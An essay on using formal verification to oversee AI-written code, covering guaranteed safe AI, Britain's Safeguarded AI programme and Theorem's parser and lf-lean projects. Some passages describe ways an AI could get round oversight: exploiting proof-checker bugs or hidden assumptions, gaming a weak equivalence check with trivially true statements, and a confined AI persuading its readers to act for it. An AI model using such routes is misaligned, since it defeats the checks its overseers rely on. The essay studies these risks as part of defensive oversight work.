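# Theorem's case for formal verification of AI-written code as scalable oversight

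## Formal verification and the proposals for provably safe AI, up to 2024

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. For decades, its users were mostly researchers and the makers of a few critical systems. Since about 2023, some people who work on AI safety have wanted to use it to let humans rely on AI-produced work that no human has read in full. Theorem, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, argues for this use with AI-written code.

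Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. Code is a clear example. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan that a British research programme published in May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Ammann gives a more modest example, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Reviewing such a program line by line uses up much of the time that the AI saved, and the reviewer can still miss a mistake. Tests are quicker but cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. A second AI can review the code, but someone must then decide whether to trust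 that AI.

### What a proof about a program consists of

Before anyone can prove that a function sorts a list of numbers correctly, someone has to write a specification, which is a precise statement of what "correct" means. A first attempt might require only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. This useless program would therefore have a short, valid proof of correctness.

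So the specification must also require the output to have the same elements as the input. If this means only that both lists contain the same values, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet the specification. Specifications therefore usually require each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

Many programs meet the full specification. One is insertion sort, which takes the input's numbers one at a time and puts each into the output just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof begins with the output empty, and therefore in order. If the output is in order before a step, it is still in order afterward, because the new number goes after everything smaller and before everything at least as large. Each step also adds exactly the number taken from the input. Because both facts hold at every step, the proof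 covers lists of any length, while a thousand tests would cover only a thousand lists.

A computer can check such an argument if it is written in a proof assistant, software with a formal language for statements and their proofs. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are the two that matter most here. Each has a kernel, a small part that checks every proof step against the same rules of logic, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

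Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one, and the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro build much of their case on this difference in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They explain that a proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. With two symbols and a proof 40 symbols long, there are about a trillion candidates. Good intermediate steps greatly reduce the search. Someone who guesses the right halfway point can look for two proofs of 20 symbols each, with about two million candidates in total. The time needed to check a finished proof grows only in proportion to its length. A 300-line Python program can check proofs in Metamath, one of the older proof systems.

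This suits language models, which are prolific and unreliable. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm.

A proof takes some things for granted that the checker cannot settle. These are its trusted base: the specification, the kernel, and the model of the machine or programming language. The sorting proof assumes that the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) translates faithfully. If the compiler has its own proof, the user need trust only the specification and the proof checker, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of one such compiler. That is nearly right, though the chip must also behave as the compiler's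 proof assumes. The kernel cannot detect a faulty specification, such as one that lets a sorting program return the empty list.

### Why the method stayed rare

The standard example of how much work formal verification takes is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Kleppmann works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for each line of the program. Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that only a few hundred people in the world could do this work. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, took less work, at roughly 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, but it was also a research project by specialists.

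For most software, formal verification cost more than the bugs it would have prevented. Developers had even less reason to pay for it because users bear much of the cost of a bug. Where the stakes were high enough to justify the expense, the results could be very good. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by hired hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle to wider use was the price, which began to fall steeply in 2026.

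### Proofs enforced by hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted far more from proof than reliable software. They worried that nobody would be able to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at all kinds of tasks. They reasoned that because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, people can demand proofs from an AI whose motives they do not trust.

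The plan has a software half and a hardware half. The software would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. AI would discover the algorithms, then write the code and the proof. Humans would stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them find omissions, and no AI would write the proof checker. The finished product would mostly exclude the neural networks used to discover the algorithms, because their inner workings are too messy to verify.

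The hardware half of the proposal covers enforcement. Chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would run only programs that had a valid proof. In the paper's example, a terrorist group plans to release an engineered virus but finds every machine it needs locked in this way.

The paper's subtitle calls this the *only* path to control. The argument relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has finitely many states. If no proof exists that it is safe, then some sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a capable enough adversary may find that sequence. This reasoning holds for a computer considered as a mathematical object. It is much weaker for a drone or a laboratory, because a safety proof would cover only a description of the system, and an adversary can attack whatever the description omits.

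The paper's list of supposedly easy targets has a smaller version of the same problem. The paper says it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That may be true, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials and can get in without violating the specification.

### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 a larger group, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the approach a common structure and a name, guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an inspectable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world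 model.

Verifying a sorting program requires no world model, because its specification relates only inputs to outputs. A specification such as "never take an action that injures someone" concerns the effects of an output, so verifying it requires a model of what happens after the output leaves the computer.

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would give if they worked. The levels are far apart:

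| Component | Bottom level | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
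| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that hunts for inputs on which the system fails | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, where one at least knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. A formal proof counts as level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues add that such proofs don't need to reach level 10, because people need not understand the proof, or even the system, as long as they understand a checker of a few hundred lines. This is probably the paper's most useful point for anyone hoping to supervise more code than people can read.

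"Guaranteed" is a slightly misleading word here, since the guarantee may be a probability. In the paper's simple example, a proof shows that a system stays safe for *n* steps relative to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000 steps. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but the model's small error rate compounds over the additional steps.

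The worked examples range from translating code to stabilising the climate. In the first, an AI translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the two programs to do the same thing and the new one to lack certain classes of security flaw. The world model covers only the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do, whereas in the climate example it is a model of the climate.

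### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) attacked this component. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the threats people most fear from AI occur in a physical world for which no adequate system of symbols exists. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee about the logic of the design, but it did not guarantee the landing or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for perhaps a fifth of the risk.

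Biology is even harder. According to Dickson, proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Better theorem provers would not help much, because the difficulty is in the modelling and measurement that must come before the proof. Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would not establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

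Proponents had already given part of their answer in the 2024 paper, arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Agustín Martínez Suñé, replying to Dickson, added that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. That is accurate for the 2024 paper but less so for the 2023 one, which promised that no malicious user could coax an AI into doing what it "provably cannot do".

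The fuller reply is Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which relies on the difference between a sound model and an exact one. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is inexact, but if the temperature does stay below 50, the model is sound and a proof can rely on it. Ammann applies this to the virus, arguing that we can check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a body. Because the test errs on the safe side, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. If the world departs from the model, a monitor can detect this and hand control to a simpler backup system.

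This is a good answer to the claim that one must model everything. But somebody still has to establish that the simplified model is sound, and no proof assistant can do that. Dickson's essay had mentioned that a dangerous sequence might do its harm by being inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, in which case the virus's ability to enter cells is irrelevant. As in the empty-list example, but with higher stakes, the property checked is different from the one intended. The test checks whether the virus can infect a person, while the original question was whether the sequence is dangerous.

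The proponents also made some concessions. Commenting on Ammann's essay, Omohundro denied having proposed that machines should determine which DNA sequences are safe. He said a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the hardware would enforce the list. The 2023 paper had described AI that would not release designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Ammann recommended the approach for areas with settled science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but did not think it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

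Other sceptics thought such concessions undermined the proposals. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes the method, complained of papers that "substantially over-claim". One commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that verification is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important.

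The two sides mostly agreed about software, however. Dickson wanted work on code verification to continue, since AI may soon run power plants and water treatment. Ammann expected securing critical software to be a large gain even if the method was never extended to physical systems. They did not settle whether this counts as AI safety. The same commenter welcomed better software security but said "it's not really an AI safety agenda". Another answered that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a safety plan fails if someone steals the model it depends on. This connection to AI safety is real but indirect, because a proof about a program holds regardless of its author's aims and does not change them.

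### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David "davidad" Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began work in mid-2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a layer of verified checks between a powerful AI and the world, and show that it worked in industries where mistakes are dangerous. This was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should only be deployed this way. Nine teams were working on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A further £18 million was to fund machine learning, so that AI systems could use the programme's tools.

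ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the skills the programme was meant to fund would soon emerge without it. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

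Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. The thesis of May 2026 moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also set aside the original political aim, at least for the time being, judging timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme had already dropped a planned second round of physical-world applications. By November 2026 it was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, their targets range from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. In early December the agency was still inviting proposals for verified security software, with a separate team to attack what the builders produce. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

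ARIA dropped the gatekeeper before anyone had built one, so none of this shows that it could not have worked. But the programme's work now falls within what Dickson was willing to concede. Its thesis also acknowledges that people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions once machines write the proofs. As verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and one part of the programme now exists to help people read them.

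## Theorem's argument, 2025 to January 2026

In Daniel Filan's March 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Jason Gross announced that he and Rajashree Agrawal were founding a start-up. They expected a large amount of AI-written code and wanted automated verification to be ready for it, but had not decided whether the company should be for-profit. The start-up became Theorem and joined the spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies. Y Combinator's *Theorem* page lists a team of four.

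Theorem then raised $6 million in a seed round led by Khosla Ventures, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The *Theorem* page in AngelBacked's investor database dates the round to 27 January 2026. Y Combinator, Halcyon and the Safe AI Fund (SAIF) also took part. In *Accelerating Safely*, SAIF's founder, Geoff Ralston, welcomes any company whose work relates to AI safety or security. The *Mathematics for Safe AI* page of ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, lists a project by Gross, Theorem and Redwood Research among 15 grants of up to £500,000 each.

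### From proofs about networks to proofs about programs

As a doctoral student at MIT, Gross worked on formally verified cryptographic code that now helps secure web connections. He estimates the work took fifteen person-years. Agrawal is a machine-learning research engineer. Before founding Theorem, the two tried to prove properties of neural networks themselves.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were correct about 99.9% of the time. Anyone can prove such a figure by brute force, running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. Gross told Filan that the brute-force check takes about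 a minute and a half for four numbers, and that for twenty it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. Each network gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, then copies the numbers with the most weight. With this knowledge, the researchers proved that a network which handles certain simple inputs correctly, those with at most three different numbers, must also handle the more varied inputs that combine them. They could then skip the varied inputs. Simplifying parts of the network as well made the proofs shorter still, but weaker:

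| What the proof does | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only simple inputs | 34 million | 95% |
| Also simplifies parts of the network | 2 million | 70% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three cases, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less of that accuracy. The researchers' explanation of a network leaves out many small numbers in its weights, which look like noise and do little harm in practice. A proof must allow for the worst way they could combine, and this worst case grows each time one part of the network feeds into another. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately before multiplying them, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short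 explanation of why the noise stays small.

That was a problem in a network with one layer. Gross told Filan that he did not expect compact proofs about large models as companies deploy them, though he saw some hope in retraining a model to make proofs about it easier. Filan also asked what one would prove. Safety, unlike the largest of four numbers, has no exact definition. Gross suggested starting with a crude substitute, such as a second model judging the output safe, and studying the proof to learn why the output passes.

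Gross concluded that, for anyone who wants guarantees, it "makes a lot more sense to prove things about the outputs" than about the AI. Where mistakes are dangerous, he would have a language model write an ordinary program for the job rather than put the model in charge. The program needs far less computation than the model, and the model can write it to make the proof easier. Filan objected that planes still have pilots and airports still have controllers, probably because nobody can write a program that does their work as well. Gross said he might be failing to imagine how powerful future proof systems would be. This does not fully answer Filan, since some dangerous jobs may need the kind of messy system that Gross wants to keep out.

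### Four premises

Theorem argues that AI will write more code than people can review, but that people can review a specification, because it is much shorter than the code. It also argues that AI can write a proof that the code meets the specification, and that a proof assistant can check the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

Gross thinks there is already more AI-written code than people can review. He told VentureBeat that he would not know how to review 60,000 lines of code. Theorem's *lf-lean*, a post from February 2026, adds that the effort of reviewing code grows in proportion to its volume, while AI's capacity to write code grows exponentially. This is a good reason to doubt that people can keep reading everything, but it does not show that they need proofs. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer, which takes fewer resources than proofs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*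 (Trębacz, 2025) reports that this reviewer examined every change to the company's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. However, the same model, Codex, both wrote and reviewed code, so the reviewer could share the writer's blind spots. Favourable reactions also do not measure how many bugs it missed.

The case for reviewing specifications is easiest to see in mathematics. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long and difficult for most people to check, while the theorem is short. If a proof assistant checks the proof, a person only needs to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Some software specifications are nearly as easy to review. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so the specification is that the old and new programs behave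 the same. Gross proposed refactoring as one of Theorem's first demonstrations. The specification stays short even if the program is enormous, but a new program that matches the old one will also reproduce its bugs.

New software has no old version to match, so somebody must write down what it should do. This is hard even for experts. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an essay sympathetic to the approach, describes the lack of good tools for it as a problem nobody has come close to solving. A short specification can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss, like the one that let a sorting program return an empty list. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

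The claim that AI can write the proofs was more speculative in March 2025 than it was ten months later. Gross argued that proofs about programs tend to be longer than proofs in competition mathematics but less ingenious. A typical one works through hundreds of cases to show that a program never reads past the end of a list. He thought the leading models could already write such proofs if they had examples to imitate and could read the proof assistant's error messages. But he also expected difficulties, because even a small mistake invalidates a proof, whereas programmers can often work around one in code.

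Size was another difficulty. Verification has traditionally required 10 to 100 lines for each line of the program, so verifying Linux, with its 30 million lines, could take 3 billion. This did not worry Gross much, because it is easier to buy more computing time than to hire more specialists. Checking proofs can also be slow. In his doctoral thesis, he estimated that one proof would take over 4 million years to check. He blamed the proof assistants rather than the mathematics. He expected large improvements to be easy, since he guessed that at most two performance engineers had worked on the proof assistant Rocq in its roughly 40 years.

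Results from 2025 support some of his optimism. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reported that AI could prove existing code correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof from a specification, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that these were off-the-shelf models. It also describes a more realistic case from early 2026, in which a team used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

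Separate tasks also leave out much of what makes verification difficult. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois reports that the worst frustrations rarely came from individual theorems. More often, an earlier design decision turned out to be wrong, and many definitions and proofs had to change. Gross told VentureBeat in January 2026 that AI now writes all of the proofs. But about a week later, Theorem conceded in its own post that models were "not yet good enough at verification to fully realize this vision".

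Theorem's claim that a proof can be checked without trusting the prover is the strongest part of its argument, because a kernel applies the same rules to every proof. But the claim holds only if the checker works as intended, and a capable AI might look for ways around it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns against presuming that code is good because it is formal. A proof might exploit a bug in the checker or quietly add an assumption from which anything follows. People who distrust the AI therefore still need to audit the checker and the assumptions, which is much less work than auditing every program.

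### Defence against cheaper attacks

Gross also argues for verification on security grounds, because AI is making software flaws much easier to find and exploit. Defenders who rely on searching for flaws themselves have to search harder each time attackers' models improve, and an attacker needs only one flaw they missed. Gross wants "asymmetric defense", meaning protection that does not require ever more resources. If someone has proved that no input can make a program overwrite its own memory, a more capable attacker cannot find such an input either. The defender needs a new proof only when the program changes.

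Even a modest-sounding guarantee can rule out a lot. Gross gave Filan the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code in the browser could make it print, so the proof would also rule out such attacks. It would not rule out a flaw that let an attacker read saved passwords but do nothing else.

Gross told VentureBeat that only verification could protect software for more than a few generations of models. This is plausible for flaws in the program, but attackers can also target the hardware or the staff. He also suggested that formal verification had become so cheap that leaving it out of critical systems might count as gross negligence. Theorem's main published customer case does not establish this, because it may not have involved a proof.

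### A parser that nobody reviewed

The customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old parser, a program that turns raw data into a form other software can use. The parser leaked memory, crashed and handled only 10 megabits per second. The customer needed 1 gigabit per second, a hundred times as much, without new errors.

According to VentureBeat, Theorem's system wrote a 16,000-line replacement that reached this speed, and the customer deployed it without manually reviewing the code. The customer relied instead on an executable specification that condensed the 1,500 pages into a few hundred lines. If the specification was 300 lines long, a person had one line to review for about every 50 the system wrote.

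An executable specification can be slow and simple, because it only has to define the right answer for the fast program. An "equivalence-checking harness" compared the two. The harness may have proved that they agree on every possible input, or it may have tested them by comparing their results on a large number of inputs. A parser that mishandles one file in a billion could easily pass such a test.

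Gross said the customer could be confident that the parser loses no information. This property is useful but limited, since a parser that always swapped two fields would also lose no information. Comparing the parser with a complete specification would catch the swap, provided the specification had the fields in the right order. Someone who understands the 1,500-page document well therefore still has to check a few hundred lines against it. The case makes it believable that people can safely deploy code they have not read, but the account is Theorem's own and the customer is anonymous.

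### Fractional proof decomposition

Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* (October 2025) describes a method for catching rare bugs that combines ideas from proof with ordinary testing. Large projects have a limited budget for running tests, so these bugs often survive until a customer finds them.

The bug in the title affected top-K sampling, in which a language model chooses its next word from only the K most probable candidates. Anthropic used a faster, approximate version that had a fault. Theorem generated its tests from a high-level description of what top-K sampling should do, without using the code that reproduces the bug.

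The method, called fractional proof decomposition, combines two older techniques. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should always hold, and a computer tries many generated inputs to find one that violates it. In partial evaluation, a computer works out whatever parts of a program it can in advance, leaving a simpler program to run. Theorem claims that with the combined method, the computing needed to find a bug grows with the logarithm of the bug's rarity, whereas in ordinary testing it grows in direct proportion to the rarity.

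Random tests need about a million attempts, on average, to find a bug that affects one input in a million, and about a billion for one in a billion. With logarithmic growth, the same change in rarity increases the testing effort by only half. Guessing cannot achieve this, so the gain has to come from the structure of the program. Suppose a bug appears only when 20 independent conditions all hold, each true for half of all inputs. Random inputs meet all 20 about once in a million tries, but a method that can examine the conditions one at a time needs only a few tries for each. It would help much less with a program whose conditions cannot be separated.

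VentureBeat reported that the approach "recently identified a bug that slipped past testing at Anthropic". In the title of its post, Theorem claims only that the tests would have caught the bug. People already knew about the bug, so the example shows that the method can find a real fault from a general description, but not how often it finds unknown ones. The method is still a form of testing, so passing its tests does not prove a program correct.

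### Theorem and guaranteed safe AI

Under both Theorem's approach and the guaranteed safe AI proposals, people would rely on a checked proof rather than on the AI that produced it, but the proofs apply to different things. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted catastrophes such as a designer pandemic to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Theorem aims to prove that a program does what its specification requires. Filan found the 2024 proposal ambiguous about whether to prove things about an AI or about its outputs, and Gross firmly favored outputs.

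This choice greatly reduces the need for a world model. ARIA's research agenda, *Mathematics for Safe AI*, envisaged models that would "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". A parser needs no more of a world model than a sorting program does, so Dickson's objection about modelling the physical world mostly does not apply. It could apply again if Theorem succeeds and expands into robotics and drug synthesis, as it told VentureBeat it planned to. Engineers can prove that a robot's software stays within a speed limit without modelling the robot's surroundings, but they would need such a model to prove that the robot will never hit anyone.

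This choice leaves much of what AI does outside the method. Medical advice and most research conclusions have no formal specification to check them against. A proof about a finished program also does not cover the files an agent deleted or the messages it sent while writing the program. Someone could try to specify and verify those actions too, but would often need a model of their effects.

Mike Dodds of Galois and Evan Miyazono of the non-profit Atlas Computing named ideas of this kind "scalable formal oversight". *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* uses the term for any attempt to control AI by checking its work with formal methods, including property-based testing as well as proof. The term therefore covers both Theorem's testing method and the parser, however the harness worked. Miyazono's talk, *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, presents the approach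 as an application of guaranteed safe AI.

Gross and Agrawal similarly describe an "oversight gap" between the code that AI writes and the code that people can check, and Gross warned VentureBeat that without a "radically different economics of oversight" people would deploy systems they do not control. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* dismisses as a straw man the more ambitious idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving an AI correct. The essay on scalable formal oversight treats the AI as possibly misaligned from the start, and admits that verified code could still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to specify. It also warns that a misaligned AI confined to a computer might get out without faulty code by persuading the people who read its output to act for it.

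## The verified translation of a textbook, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, Theorem published its fullest answer to the oversight gap, an experiment called *lf-lean*. AI models translated all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, an interactive textbook on programming and proof in Rocq, into Lean. They also proved that each translation was equivalent to the original. The statements include definitions as well as theorems, but the models did not translate the textbook's proofs.

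The usual way to check such work is to read it. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues had language models translate 478 theorems into Rocq. Experts read 150 of the translations and found three errors. If the other 328 were about as accurate, they contained six or seven more.

Theorem proposes that people review a specification generator instead. This program takes one instance of a task, such as a piece of code to translate, and writes the statement that a correct result must satisfy. People review the generator once for the whole class of tasks, so their effort stays constant, or O(1), however many tasks the AI completes. Writing or reviewing a specification for each task takes O(n) effort, proportional to the number of tasks n. The single review has to be good because a mistake in the generator could affect every translation.

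### How rocq-dove checks a translation

Theorem built a prototype generator and grader, rocq-dove, for translation from Rocq to Lean. The process has five steps:

1. **Generate the specification.** From the Rocq source, rocq-dove derives a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy.
2. **Translate.** An AI agent writes a Lean version of the source.
3. **Compile back.** An existing tool, rocq-lean-import, converts the Lean version into Rocq.
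4. **Prove equivalence.** The agent writes a Rocq proof that the source and the converted version are equivalent.
5. **Grade.** The grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the required theorem and that it uses no unsupported assumptions. If it fails, the agent revises the translation or the proof.

The Lean code has to be imported back into Rocq because the theorem compares two pieces of Rocq code. The import tool works only from Lean to Rocq, so the agent still has to write the Lean translation itself. The two languages differ too much for it to copy the source symbol by symbol.

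The agent does not write the specification, so it cannot make its task easier by choosing a weaker one. The value of the result then depends on how well rocq-dove defines "equivalent".

### When two statements count as equivalent

Strict equality would be too demanding, because Rocq treats identical datatype definitions in different files as different types. Mathematicians usually relax equality to isomorphism. Two types A and B are isomorphic if there is a function from A to B and another from B to A that undo each other. A value *a* in A then corresponds to *b* in B if the first function turns *a* into *b*.

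This standard works for data but fails badly for theorems. A proof assistant treats a proposition as a type whose values are its proofs, and Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a true proposition has, in effect, one value. Any two true propositions are therefore isomorphic, since the only proof of one can be matched with the only proof of the other. By this standard, "2 = 2" is a valid translation of "1 = 1". In Theorem's own example, the trivial proposition "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", provided the compiler was correct.

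Theorem's repair, typewise isomorphism, also compares how the statements are built. If the source applies a function F to A and B, the translation must apply a function F′ to A′ and B′, where A corresponds to A′ and B to B′. F and F′ must also give isomorphic results for *every* pair of corresponding inputs:

(C ≅ C′) → (D ≅ D′) → (F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′))

One can think of "1 = 1" as the equality function applied to 1 and 1. The translation "2 = 2" fails because 2 does not correspond to 1. An agent might also try a fake equality function that ignores its inputs and always returns "True". This fails because the fake must match real equality on every input. The two agree on 1 and 1, but on 1 and 2 real equality gives a false proposition, which has no proofs and so cannot be isomorphic to "True".

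### What the models could and could not do

Over 90% of the textbook's statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. Theorem found that models did poorly when they translated a statement and everything it depends on in one attempt. Each additional dependency cut the number of successes to about a third. At that rate, success with nine dependencies is about 20,000 times rarer than with none, and no attempt with more than nine succeeded.

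Theorem therefore gave the models each statement's dependencies, already translated and verified, so each attempt covered only one new statement. Programmers split large systems into modules for much the same reason. Here the proof assistant also checks that the parts fit together exactly, so if every part passes, the whole translation is correct.

With this change, the models translated and verified 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. The other 39 were six very hard statements and 33 that depended on them. People solved the six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the remaining 33.

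Modules do not help when a single statement is long. Theorem rated 93% of statements of two to four lines as easy, half of those with 14 to 16 lines, and none with 20 or more. Human labour was not constant either. A textbook ten times as long, with the same share of very hard statements, would have taken about 150 hours of manual work. The O(1) claim is about the effort of deciding what counts as correct, and it held for that effort, since nobody had to write or review 1,276 separate specifications.

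### The 350-fold speed-up

Theorem estimates that the project would have taken people 2.75 years, with three months to write the translation and 2.5 years to verify it. It compares the 2.5 years with the 15 hours people spent on the six hard statements, and reports a speed-up of more than 350 times. At 2,000 working hours a year, the ratio is 333, which is roughly consistent with Theorem's figure.

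The figure of 2.5 years is harder to defend. Theorem surveyed large verification projects and found a median rate of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. An appendix applies this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof in *lf-lean*, but that would give 84 years, not 2.5. The rate counts lines of the program being verified, not lines of proof. Theorem's figure probably comes from the textbook's roughly 6,000 lines of Rocq statements, which would take 2.3 years at that rate.

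This figure depends on what one counts. The Lean translation is about 25,000 lines, which would take nearly ten years at the same rate. At the rate of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, the 6,000 lines of Rocq would take about 14 years. But textbook definitions are presumably easier to verify than an operating system, so the true figure could also be lower than Theorem's.

The 15 hours don't include the time spent building the tools. The post credits Jason Gross with the generator and grader, three other people with work on the software that ran the agents, and three more with extracting the statements from the textbook. If Theorem uses the same tools on many codebases, the time spent building them becomes small per codebase. A specification generator is meant to be reused this way, but *lf-lean* covers only one textbook. A project manager deciding whether to translate a single codebase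 would have to count both the work of building the tools and the computing used by the models, which wrote about 7 million lines of proof.

### Tasks without an old version

A specification generator suits translation and optimisation, as it does refactoring, because the old program defines what is correct. Theorem argues that the method applies much more widely, because as a codebase grows, "a lot of feature implementation" also preserves the behaviour of existing features, and the new specification then follows easily from the old ones.

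This is true of some features. If a word processor gains a second file format, saving a document in the new format and reopening it should give the same document as before. But suppose a programmer adds discounts to a billing system. The old program supplies part of the specification, since customers without a discount should pay what they paid before. Somebody still has to decide whether the discount applies before or after tax, and whether a customer can combine two discounts. Theorem gives no figures on how much feature work resembles each example.

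The specifications that people must write are also easy to get wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person. The audit found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 13 other cases the English had more than one reasonable reading, so an AI could write a defensible specification and still fail to match the official one. *lf-lean* avoids this problem because its source is already formal. For new behaviour described in English, people still have to review each specification, and their effort grows with the number of features.

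### From a textbook to a compiler

In a Hacker News discussion of Theorem's post, one commenter was not surprised that AI could do the translation, since *Logical Foundations* is a Rocq tutorial that covers the basics. He compared the project to porting a tutorial's test suite to another programming language and finding that the tests still pass. Theorem had conceded that "textbook problems are not real-world software engineering". It also noted that the models had probably seen the textbook in training, though proving a translation equivalent is a different task from proving the original theorem.

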